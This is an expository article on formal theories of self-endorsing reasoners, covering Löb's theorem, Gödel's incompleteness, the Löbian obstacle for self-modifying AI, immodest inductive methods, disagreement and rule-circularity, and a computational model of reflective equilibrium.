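# Reflective coherence: formal theories of reasoners that endorse their own standards

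## What it means for a reasoner to endorse its own standards

A reasoner is reflectively coherent when its standards for judging beliefs are acceptable by those same standards. Logicians, epistemologists and people who study self-modifying machines have each looked for a precise version of this idea, but the most direct version soon runs into a problem. Suppose a machine checks proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It goes through each proof line by line and believes the conclusion whenever every line is correct. If its beliefs are just the theorems of PA, it can't assert in advance that everything PA proves is true, even though all its beliefs came from such proofs and are true.

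Saying exactly what the machine cannot assert takes some vocabulary from logic.

### Theories that describe their own proofs

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a machine can check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that there must be a mechanical way to tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule properly. For example, a simple theory might have one axiom, "0 is even", and one rule, which allows the step from "n is even" to "n + 2 is even". The lines "0 is even", "2 is even", "4 is even" then prove that 4 is even, and checking them takes no insight.

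PA is much richer. Its basic axioms define how adding one, addition and multiplication work. It also includes induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. For example, x + 0 = x is a basic axiom, but proving that 0 + n = n for every n requires induction. This equation holds for 0, and if it holds for n, then 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1.

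Statements about numbers can describe proofs through a coding that Kurt Gödel devised for his incompleteness theorems of 1931. The coding gives each symbol a number, then packs a formula's sequence of numbers into a single number. If "0" gets 1 and "=" gets 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, which packs into 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 gives the formula back. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number too. Then "p codes a correct proof of the formula coded by x" is a relation between numbers, like "p is a multiple of x", but far longer to write out.

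The provability predicate, written □, builds on that relation. □A is the arithmetical formula "some number codes a proof of A". For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true, and PA proves it, because whenever PA proves a sentence it also proves that the sentence has a proof. The search for such a number has no upper limit. Testing one candidate proof is a finite calculation, but no finite number of failed candidates shows that A has no proof.

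The consistency statement for PA, Con(PA), is the statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, written ¬□(0 = 1). We can rule out any particular number, such as 90, by calculation, but PA cannot prove the general statement. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency statement, and PA is such a theory.

The soundness schema is a stronger requirement. This schema, which logicians call a reflection principle, is the list of all statements of the form □A → A, "if A is provable in this theory, then A", with one entry for each sentence A. A list is needed because, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, the language of PA contains no formula that defines truth for that language, so no single sentence in it can express "everything PA proves is true". If A is 2 + 2 = 4, PA proves the entry because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. If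 A is 0 = 1, the entry amounts to Con(PA), which PA does not prove. Löb's theorem shows that, in general, PA proves □A → A only when it also proves A.

### Consistent, correct, self-endorsing

People who describe a theory as "trusting itself" tend to conflate three properties. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is correct, or sound, if it proves only truths. It is self-endorsing if it proves a favourable claim about itself, and in the strongest form it proves every instance of its own soundness schema. A correct theory is always consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true, but none of the other implications between these properties holds in general.

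Peano Arithmetic (PA) is consistent and correct without endorsing itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers, but PA proves the formal statement "if A is provable in PA, then A" only when it already proves A.

A theory can endorse itself without being trustworthy. PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom is inconsistent, so it proves every sentence in its language. These include every favorable claim it can express about itself, such as its own consistency statement and every instance of its soundness schema. But because it proves everything, a proof in it is no evidence that a sentence is true.

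Consistency alone is also easy to achieve. PA remains consistent if we add the false axiom ¬Con(PA), that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. A contradiction in the new theory would yield a PA proof of Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out. For any particular number, the theory proves that this number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it also proves that some number does. A machine that reasoned this way would never contradict itself, but it would be wrong about arithmetic and would hold that its own axioms lead to a contradiction.

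So a good self-report is poor evidence of quality, which is the old worry about circular justification in formal terms. One reason to want a self-report anyway, even though PA gets everything right without one, is that accepting a theory seems to commit a person to more than its theorems. It would be odd to use PA every day and have no opinion on whether its theorems are true. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) discusses a way to make this exact, with an operator that assigns to each theory the commitments that come with accepting it. Given two principles about how the operator behaves, those commitments include at least all of "uniform reflection", the soundness schema extended to formulas about an arbitrary number n. Someone who rejects the principles can reject the conclusion. But the result explains why the machine's inability to prove its own soundness looks like a defect,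 since anyone who accepts its axioms seems committed to that soundness.

### Four requirements

The question became more pressing when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, asked it about machines that rewrite themselves or build others. The Löbian obstacle is the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for an agent that must trust another agent reasoning in the same theory. In his announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explains why they start from proofs even though proofs are a poor fit to most real environments. A self-modifying machine may change itself many times, so no change should add a sizeable independent risk of catastrophe. With an independent 1 percent risk per change, the chance of getting through a hundred changes is about 37 percent. A proof from true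 axioms adds no such risk per step. Yudkowsky also concedes that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work, and compares it to describing perfect chess play with unlimited computing power before trying to build a real chess program.

What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted from a theory comes to four requirements.

Trust must be able to pass down an endless line of successors without any of them having to be weaker than its predecessor. A successor is an agent that another agent builds, or an agent's own later self after a modification. For example, a machine that uses Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added axiom Con(PA), which states that PA is consistent, can vouch for the consistency of a successor's theory if the successor uses plain PA. But each such step weakens the theory, so the line eventually ends.

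Naturalistic trust means trusting an external prover as one trusts one's own reasoning. A person who relies on a pocket calculator has no special reason to doubt the same model on a colleague's desk. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that lacks this trust. The machine may take a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. To save time, it builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and reports when it has found a proof of A. The report gives the machine □A (A is provable), but without the soundness schema it cannot infer A from □A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

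A reasoner has reflective trust if it approves of its own program when it inspects it. A bookkeeper who read a full description of her own methods and decided she would never hire anyone who used them would have reason to worry about her books. In Weaver's example, a machine finds a short proof that it could prove A, but the proof of A is astronomically long. The machine can't act until it has written out the long proof.

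A quick repair for both of Weaver's cases is to program the machine so that proving □A permits whatever proving A permits. This changes what the machine does but not what it can assert. It also fails if the machine proves "A or □A" but cannot prove either half, a case Weaver credits to Cameron Freer, because then neither permission applies. Ignoring the boxes altogether does not work either. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Removing "PA proves" from both parts of that conditional leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

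Quantified coherence is the requirement that whenever a theory proves "for every n, A(n) is provable", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". Suppose a cloakroom attendant is sure that, for any ticket number, a look at the rail would prove that the coat is there. We would expect her to agree that all the coats are there. A theory that proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on one at a time, without proving that every case has a proof, need not prove the general conclusion, because there may be no general reason behind the separate results.

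Weaver shows that no consistent formal theory containing PA has quantified coherence, although it sounds like the mildest of the four properties. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory". The theory can prove that A(n) is provable for every n by considering two cases. If n codes no such proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so A(n) is provable. If n does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). With quantified coherence, the theory could then prove that no n codes a proof of 0 = 1. This is its own consistency statement, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove unless it is inconsistent.

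Weaver still thinks it reasonable for the machine to *act* on a proof that every case is provable as it would on a proof of the general statement. That seems right, and it suggests reading the four requirements as a description of a theory that nobody has yet. At least one of them needs a weaker wording before any consistent theory as strong as PA could meet it. The 2013 paper claimed only to have partly addressed the underlying puzzles. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, listed trust in much smarter successors among the major open problems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the Löbian obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and proposes instead approximate trust over a limited time.

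Reflective coherence has no agreed definition. Weaver uses "reflectively coherent" only for the quantified property. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the whole line of work as a search for conditions under which an agent can reason about its successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism". This describes two ways to fail but doesn't define success. It's probably best to treat reflective coherence as an aim, and to ask which property each formal proposal secures.

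### What the direct version combines

The direct version requires a theory at least as strong as PA, with classical logic, sentences that can refer without restriction to the theory's own proofs, beliefs held with certainty, and trust in all of the theory's proofs at once. Each proposal for avoiding the obstacle gives up or weakens at least one of these requirements.

One option is to give up some mathematical strength. Some systems of arithmetic can prove their own consistency, but they are too weak to prove that any two numbers have a product. Dropping classical logic is not enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gödel's theorems also hold for theories with intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. Weaver restricts classical logic and also gives up the general step from "A is assertible" to "A".

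The trouble also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once they admit self-referential sentences. It proposes weaker logics to replace them.

Giving up certainty may be the most promising of these moves, though it is also the least worked out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a procedure that estimates quantities from heuristic arguments and may revise its estimates later. If such an estimator were told that a good argument exists for thinking some quantity large, it could raise its estimate before being given the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid that. The paper doesn't investigate further, because doing so properly would require a much clearer picture of how such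 an estimator might work.

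## Standards that recommend themselves

Even an inconsistent theory endorses itself, so self-endorsement can't be enough to make a standard good. It might still be necessary, since it is hard to see why anyone would keep using a standard that ranked another above itself. Philosophers have developed this idea mainly for methods of learning from evidence, which give estimates instead of proofs.

### Methods that rank a rival higher

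An inductive method is a fixed rule for turning evidence into credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A reasoner can use her method to estimate unknown quantities, such as the speed of a horse in tomorrow's race. The accuracy of an inductive method is also unknown, so she can use her method to estimate its own accuracy and that of its rivals. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, Lewis (1971) calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival.

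He argues that a good method must be immodest. Suppose a farmer relies on one forecaster for everything, and the forecaster tells her that a colleague is more accurate. If she really trusts the forecaster, she should take this advice too and start listening to the colleague. Likewise, nobody who wants accuracy can settle on a method that isn't immodest, because trusting it would give them a reason to switch to another. This doesn't count against PA, which doesn't prove its own soundness but doesn't rank another theory above itself either.

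Lewis applied the condition to the λ-methods, a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied, to see how much it rules out. To predict the colour of the next ball from an urn, a λ-method takes the balls drawn so far, adds λ imaginary balls divided equally among the possible colours, and uses the resulting proportions as its credences. With two colours and a single red ball drawn, λ = 2 gives a credence of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3 that the next ball is red. A larger λ makes the method learn more slowly, and with λ = 0 it uses the observed proportions without adjustment.

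Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error of estimated proportions and proved that exactly one λ-method is immodest on any given sample, so requiring immodesty singles out one method. When the sample is empty, or when everything in it is of one kind, that method is λ = 0. Its user would be certain before drawing any balls that two of them will match, and certain after drawing one red ball that the next will be red. Lewis found this plainly unreasonable and suspected that the measure of accuracy was at fault.

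His formula implies that, with no evidence and a population of N things, the method with parameter λ gives its highest estimate to the method with parameter (N − 1)λ/(N + λ). If N is 1,000 and λ is 10, that is about 9.9. The method with parameter 9.9 in turn gives its highest estimate to one with a slightly lower value. Someone who switched to the recommended method each time would gradually approach λ = 0, so a search for stable trust can lead to a bad method.

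The philosopher Stephen Spielman traced the result to a mistake in the set-up, arguing that an estimate of accuracy should disregard how a method would do in circumstances that the evidence already rules out. With this change, every λ-method is immodest on any evidence. Spielman concluded that the criterion has no value, while Lewis replied that the change was a remedy. Both descriptions seem fair, since the argument about the forecaster still excludes methods that give a rival a higher estimated accuracy, but immodesty does not help in choosing among the λ-methods because they all have it.

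### Policies that cast doubt on themselves

In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) argues that a method that recommends a rival is incoherent as well as unstable. Suppose method M requires belief state X after lightning followed by a rainbow, and method N requires an incompatible state Y after the same events. Suppose M also requires its user to switch to N as soon as she sees lightning. When the rainbow appears, M requires X directly and Y through the switch to N, and she can't adopt both.

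A consistent method therefore has to favour itself, which may look like vanity. Elga imagines a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* always ranks itself first among consumer ratings magazines. The editors can answer that when they recommend a toaster, they present that recommendation as a good one, so they can't consistently rank contrary recommendations above it.

Elga argues against the conciliatory view of disagreement, which says that someone who finds that an equally informed and equally capable person disagrees with her should move towards that person's opinion. Capable philosophers reject this view, so anyone who follows it has to lose confidence in it. Elga concludes that the view gives incoherent advice, and that any fundamental policy, meaning one that no other policy governs, must be dogmatic about its own correctness. Elga instead proposes giving ground on many subjects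 but not on how to respond to disagreement.

Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, replies that Elga's argument rules out too much. Suppose a doctor makes a confident diagnosis, then learns that she is badly short of sleep, that she has taken a drug that distorts judgement, and that many sober colleagues read the same tests differently. She should lose some confidence, even if her diagnosis was correct. But any general principle that requires this will sometimes apply to itself, for instance when someone discovers that she was drugged while working out the principle. Elga's argument would then rule out that principle too.

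Exempting the principle from doubt does not help much either, because people reach their views about disagreement by the same fallible reasoning they use in the rest of philosophy. Christensen sees no basis for someone who is only moderately reliable in philosophy to be certain that they are right about disagreement.

The charge of inconsistency also needs an extra premise. Littlejohn (2019), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, points out that a person can suspend judgement on the conciliatory view and still be conciliatory about everything else, whereas a shopper cannot buy only toaster X and only toaster Y. To get a contradiction, Elga needs the principle that when someone's confidence shifts from one method to another, she should change the method she uses. Littlejohn notes that this principle has two readings. On the first, once her confidence has shifted, she ought to change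 her method. On the second, she ought only to avoid combining shifted confidence with an unchanged method, which leaves open whether she should revise her confidence or her method.

Christensen thinks that some link of this kind is part of what makes the conciliatory view attractive, so the view's supporters can't simply drop the link. But the most natural exact version gives strange results. Suppose Connie has credence 0.99 in the conciliatory view, and Steadman, whom she regards as her equal, is just as sure that people should stick to their own assessment. She splits the difference and moves to 0.5. Now she thinks it as likely as not that she should have stayed at 0.99, so she averages 0.99 and 0.5 and moves to about 0.75. This makes her more confident that she should conciliate, so she moves back down to about 0.62.

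These adjustments do settle at a stable credence c of about 0.66, which solves c = 0.5c + 0.99(1 − c). Christensen is bothered instead that the more likely Connie thinks the conciliatory view is, the less credence she is supposed to give it.

Christensen answers that two ideals are both correct but sometimes conflict: respecting evidence of one's own mistakes, and keeping one's beliefs in line with one's opinion of what the evidence supports. In some situations even the best available response violates one of them. This is a problem for anyone who wants a formal theory. If an expert logician tells someone that her proof of a logical truth is faulty, her most rational credence in that truth may be below 1, although the laws of probability require exactly 1. The dispute continues in *No hope for conciliationism* (Dixon 2024), which returns to the self-undermining charge, and *More hope for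 conciliationism* (2025), which argues the other side.

Lewis's requirement seems safer than Elga's because it is weaker. As Littlejohn observes, a conciliatory person who comes to doubt her view need not expect a rival to be more accurate. Even someone who expects her own method to do best can accept that it may not. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70 percent likely expects her forecast to be more accurate on average than a forecast of 10 percent, but she also thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will stay dry and the 10 percent forecast will be closer. So a good standard shouldn't rank a rival above itself, but meeting this condition gives its user no reason to be certain that the standard is correct.

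### Why self-endorsement comes cheap

A standard can pass this test and still be terrible. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who checks whether her crystal ball is reliable by looking into it and sees the answer "Yes".

Sensible credences pass for a reason that is hardly more impressive. Suppose that people announce a credence q that it will rain tomorrow and pay a penalty equal to the square of their error. The penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. Someone whose own credence in rain is p expects a penalty of

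p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what she announces. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. With p = 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for announcing 0.7 and 0.25 for announcing 0.9. A neighbour whose credence is 0.9 expects 0.09 for announcing 0.9 and 0.13 for announcing 0.7. Whatever the weather is like, every credence has the lowest expected penalty when that same credence is used to calculate it. Someone who is certain of rain and says so expects no penalty, but receives the maximum penalty of 1 if it stays dry.

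If the penalty is instead the plain distance between announcement and outcome, the person with credence 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for announcing 0.7 and only 0.30 for announcing 1, so she expects to do better by announcing a more extreme credence than her own. This is a reason to prefer squared error, but anyone who prefers it for this reason has chosen the measure because people then expect their own credences to do best. The calculation also assumes that the announcement doesn't affect the event, which can fail when credences refer to themselves. And it compares announcements on the same evidence, so it doesn't count against deferring to one's better-informed future credences.

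Worse cases come from methods that reverse good ones. Imagine a reasoner who expects any pattern that has held in the past to break. The sun has risen every day so far, so she predicts that it won't rise tomorrow, and she has made the same mistake every day of her life. When a friend points this out, she replies that a method that has failed so often is bound to succeed next time. She also expects induction to fail, because it has always worked. By her standard, her method is better than induction, and more evidence of its failures makes her more confident in it.

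In 1976, the philosopher Susan Haack described a similar case in deduction. She started from the usual defence of a valid rule, modus ponens, which lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". Suppose that A and "if A then B" are both true. By the truth table for "if", B is true whenever both of these are true. So B is true. The last step uses modus ponens.

Haack then defended an invalid rule in the same way. The rule lets us infer A from "if A then B" and B. Given that the street is wet if it has rained, we could conclude from a wet street that it has rained, even if someone has just washed the street. The defence runs as follows.

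1. Suppose that "if A then B" and B are both true. Then it is also true that if the conditional is true, B is true.
2. By the truth table, if A is true, then if the conditional is true, B is true.
3. So A is true.

The first two lines are correct. The third follows from them only by the invalid rule, since it goes from "if A is true, then such-and-such" and "such-and-such" to "A is true". A person who already reasons this way would find the defence as convincing as most people find the defence of modus ponens.

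### Three replies to the circle

Philosophers call a defence of a rule rule-circular when it uses the rule without listing the rule's correctness among its premises. Michael Dummett replies that whether this matters depends on the purpose of the defence. A rule-circular defence can't persuade someone who doubts the rule. But a person who already accepts modus ponens may want to know why it works, and an explanation may use what she already accepts. This seems right about explanation. However, Haack's reasoner, who uses an invalid rule, can also say that he only wants to explain a rule he accepts. Dummett could answer that the explanation is bad because the rule doesn't preserve truth, but he and the reasoner disagree about exactly that.

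Paul Boghossian proposes that a rule-circular argument, which uses the rule it defends, can justify that rule only if using the rule is part of what gives a word its meaning. For example, someone who accepts "if A then B" and A but sees no reason to accept B probably doesn't mean what we mean by "if". The proposal excludes Haack's example because reasoning from a wet street to rain isn't part of the meaning of "if".

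Boghossian's proposal has trouble with words defined by bad rules. Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which allows the step from A to "A tonk B" and from "A tonk B" to B. With it, anyone can prove any statement from any other. Boghossian has to say that such rules fail to give "tonk" a meaning, or give it a defective one. Deciding which meanings are defective seems to require a prior view about which inferences are good. It is also unclear how the proposal would help with induction. A reasoner who expects patterns to break makes terrible predictions, but she doesn't seem to misunderstand any word.

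Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom" takes a different approach. Yudkowsky grants that reasoners with reversed induction could approve of their own methods, and doesn't claim to have an argument that would persuade them. He advises examining one's ways of reasoning with everything one currently knows, including those same ways of reasoning, and exempting nothing, since the alternative would be to stop using one's mind while checking it. *Ideal Disagreement*, a 2010 blog post, takes a similar view of whole worldviews. It argues that any answer to "why this worldview and not another?" will inevitably draw on the worldview's own assumptions, so this shouldn't bother us too much.

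None of these replies excludes all the bad cases without assuming something that the bad reasoner would reject. Boghossian's comes closest, but it needs a test for good meanings. Yudkowsky acknowledges the problem more openly and attempts less, since he offers no proof that one's starting point is sound. His reply still leaves a use for self-examination, because someone who checks her arithmetic with arithmetic can discover a mistake, and someone who applies induction to her own record can learn that she does badly at predicting elections. A circular check is useful when it could have given a different result, but no record of failure could count against a reasoner who expects induction to fail.

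### Reflective equilibrium as a computation

Perhaps a reasoner does better if her general principles and her particular judgements correct each other. Nelson Goodman and John Rawls popularized this idea in philosophy, and Rawls named it reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements about cases, looks for principles that fit most of them, gives up some judgements that don't fit, reconsiders the principles, and continues until nothing needs changing. Critics have complained that this method is too vague to assess. Beisbart, Betz and Brun answer them in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021) with a model that a computer can run.

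The model begins with a fixed pool of sentences on some topic, together with the negation of each and a fixed list of which sentences imply which. The agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They may contain a hidden inconsistency, but they never include both a sentence and its negation. Her theory is a fully consistent set of sentences, called principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The model computes a score for each combination of commitments and theory from three quantities.

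- Account measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point, and each implied sentence that the agent hasn't accepted costs 0.3. If the total cost is D and the pool has N sentences, leaving out negations, then account is 1 − (D/N)².
- Systematicity rewards theories that derive a lot from a little. It is 1 − ((number of principles − 1)/(size of content))², so any theory with a single principle gets the full 1.
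- Faithfulness measures how much of the starting point survives. Each initial commitment that the agent has dropped or now denies costs 1 point, and the formula is again 1 − (D/N)². Adding new commitments costs nothing.

In the main examples, the overall score is 0.35 times account, plus 0.55 times systematicity, plus 0.10 times faithfulness. The agent holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the best score, then holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments with the best score. She repeats these steps, choosing at random between ties, until neither step changes anything.

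One small run uses seven sentences. Sentences 1 and 2 are possible principles that exclude each other. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the negation of 4. The agent starts out committed to 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which are consistent but don't fit either principle. Applying the formulas to each step gives these scores:

| Step | Change | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Overall |
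|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt 2 and 3 as principles | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Accept exactly what they imply, so deny 4 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Drop 3 as a principle | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | Drop 3 as a commitment | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

Theory and commitments already match perfectly before step 3, but the agent disturbs the match in that step because a theory with one principle is simpler. She then gives up an initial commitment to restore the match. Nothing changes after step 4, and she ends with principle 2 and everything it implies.

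She could just as well have ended with principle 1, because at the first step the theory made of 1 and 7 scores the same as the theory made of 2 and 3, and the choice between them is random. The two final states contradict each other on sentences 4 and 6, and both have the best possible score from this starting point.

Agents with other starting points reach the same principle. An agent who begins with commitments 3, 4 and 5 ends with principle 1. So does an agent who also begins with 2, which makes her initial commitments inconsistent, and an agent who begins with 3, 4, 5, 7 and the negation of 6. Beisbart and colleagues also prove that the process always stops, since there are finitely many states and the score never falls. But it can stop before reaching the best score, because each step improves only half of the state.

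In 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95 percent ended at a state with the best possible score. Of these, 75 percent were full equilibria, in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. When the weights varied at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 percent. Andreas Freivogel later used simulations of the model to study whether agents converge, and found that the process increases their agreement without leading them all to one view.

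These results answer the charge of vagueness and make some old disputes more precise. For example, some critics call the method too conservative. In the model, how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness, which the general idea of reflective equilibrium doesn't determine. The agent can't revise the weights or the list of which sentences imply which. If that list included Haack's invalid inferences, the agent would reach equilibrium with them still on it.

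The process also doesn't remove a bad starting point. If an agent starts with any consistent sentence as her only principle, and with exactly the commitments that follow from it, then account, systematicity and faithfulness are all 1. The state has a perfect score, so she never leaves it, even if the principle is that every pattern observed so far is about to break. Beisbart and colleagues model narrow equilibrium, but they suggest a way to add background theories that principles and commitments may not contradict. A background theory that included the record of past predictions might exclude this principle, provided that the agent didn't use the principle to interpret the record.

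## Löb's theorem and the limits of a theory's trust in itself

When squared error measures accuracy, even a foolish credence has the best expected accuracy by its own lights. PA proves only truths about numbers, yet it can't prove that its proofs lead only to truths. The explanation comes from Martin Löb's answer to a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence that says, through code numbers, that PA does not prove it. That sentence is true, and PA doesn't prove it. Henkin asked about a sentence that says PA *does* prove it. Such a sentence could seemingly be either true and provable or false and unprovable. In 1955 Löb showed that PA proves it, and his argument also settles how much PA can prove about its own reliability.

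### Three conditions and a self-referring sentence

Löb's proof relies on three facts about the provability predicate, which logicians call the derivability conditions.

1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. PA proves □A → □□A.

The first holds because a proof of A has some code number p, and PA can prove by calculation that p codes a proof of A. The second holds because a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A can be written one after the other, with B added as the last line, to give a proof of B. The third is the first condition proved inside PA. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, an online textbook, estimates that the full argument for it takes about a dozen pages.

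The first condition doesn't give A → □A, "if A is true, then PA proves it". That statement is false when A is Con(PA), which is true but not provable in PA.

Theories much weaker than PA also meet the conditions. According to *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026), induction for formulas of the form "some number passes this finite check" is enough. The conditions don't define provability, since the formula "x codes a sentence" also satisfies all three. Whatever follows from the conditions therefore applies to any notion that satisfies them, which may include belief.

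Löb's proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula C(x) there is a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ C(⌜D⌝), where ⌜D⌝ is D's code number. In words, D means "my code number has property C".

An English sentence can also describe itself without using the words "this sentence". Putting the phrase "is hard to read when it follows its own quotation" after its own quotation gives such a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* does the same with numbers. Let B(x) be the formula "putting the number x into the formula with code x gives a sentence with property C". Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be B(k). D says that putting k into the formula with code k gives a sentence with property C. The formula with code k is B(x), and putting k into it gives D, so D says that D itself has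 property C. The construction isn't circular, because substituting a number into a formula is a calculation that PA can describe.

### The proof, line by line

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which the textbook illustrates with Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then what S says holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is what S says. So S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

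PA has no formula for truth, so its language cannot express S. Löb replaced truth with provability. Assume that PA proves □A → A for some sentence A. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L, meaning "if L is provable, then A", for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → A). The rest of the proof takes eleven lines.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → A) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → A)) | line 1, condition 1 |
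| 3 | □L → □(□L → A) | line 2, condition 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □A) | line 3, condition 2 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | condition 3 |
| 6 | □L → □A | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □A → A | assumption |
| 8 | □L → A | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | line 8, diagonal lemma |
| 10 | □L | line 9, condition 1 |
| 11 | A | lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for any A and show that a proof of L would yield a proof of A. Only line 7 involves trust, because it moves from "A has a proof" to "A is true". The result is "if L has a proof, A is true", which is equivalent to L. PA has therefore proved L, and A follows.

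Suppose a mathematician proved in PA that some conjecture is true if PA proves it. By Löb's theorem, she could then prove the conjecture itself in PA, even if her argument contained no information about its subject. PA therefore proves □A → A only when A is already a theorem, which makes the implication useless. This doesn't expose a contradiction in PA.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. If H says "H is provable", PA proves □H → H and therefore proves H. Tarski's theorem follows too. A formula that defined truth would satisfy the three conditions, and PA would prove "if A is true, then A" for every A. The same eleven-line proof would then show that PA proves every sentence.

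Small changes to the conditions do little to avoid Löb's theorem. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) shows that the theorem still holds with a weakened form of the third condition. Payor's lemma, a related result used in the study of cooperating programs, can be proved without the sentence L.

PA proves a version of Löb's theorem, □(□A → A) → □A. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that this principle, together with the usual rules for □, yields every general law of provability that PA proves and that can be written with □ and the logical connectives. So logicians have not overlooked some other general principle of self-trust that PA proves, at least in this vocabulary. A mechanical procedure decides whether any proposed law is among those PA proves.

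### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

Let A be the contradiction 0 = 1, so that □A → A amounts to Con(PA). If PA proves Con(PA), then by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. The same holds for any theory that meets the conditions, provided □ stands for provability in that theory.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □A → A, and add ¬A to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□A, "PA does not prove A". But PA fails to prove A exactly when adding ¬A produces no contradiction, and PA can verify this. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves A. Given ¬A, trusting PA's proofs of A is therefore equivalent to claiming that the enlarged theory is consistent.

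### What a theory can still accept

A machine can still accept a proof that someone shows it. For any particular number p, PA proves "if p codes a proof of A, then A". If p codes such a proof, PA proves A, and if it doesn't, PA proves that by calculation. The soundness statement □A → A generalises this to all numbers p, and PA proves that generalisation only if it proves A.

A stronger theory can also prove a weaker one sound. Standard set theory proves that PA is consistent and that its theorems are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Gödel's theorem concerns what a system can derive within itself, and leaves open whether mathematicians can establish its consistency by a conclusive argument elsewhere. But a person who doubts PA has little reason to be comforted by a proof that assumes more. David Hilbert had hoped to justify strong theories using much weaker ones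 that deal only with finite manipulations of symbols. Gödel's theorem rules that out, because if a strong theory can't prove its own consistency, a weaker one can't prove it either.

More surprisingly, PA proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms. The natural argument for PA's consistency is that its axioms are true, its rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false. PA can't express this argument in general because it can't define truth. However, as *Provability of Consistency* (2026) explains, for each n PA has a formula that defines truth for sentences up to complexity n, and it proves that its axioms up to that complexity are true in this sense. The axioms in any finite set all have complexity below some n, and a standard procedure rewrites proofs from them so that no line is much more complex than the axioms. PA can therefore make the argument for that set, using a truth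 formula that covers every line of these proofs.

PA proves each finite set of its axioms consistent, but each set needs its own truth formula and its own consistency proof. No single PA proof covers all of these sets, so PA does not prove its own consistency this way, even though any proof uses only finitely many axioms. It also follows that no finite set of axioms is equivalent to PA. If one were, PA would prove that set consistent and so prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

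### Each case provable, but not all together

All these examples have the same gap between proving each case and proving the general statement. Quantified coherence, the property that lets a theory infer "for every n, A(n)" from "for every n, A(n) is provable", would close this gap.

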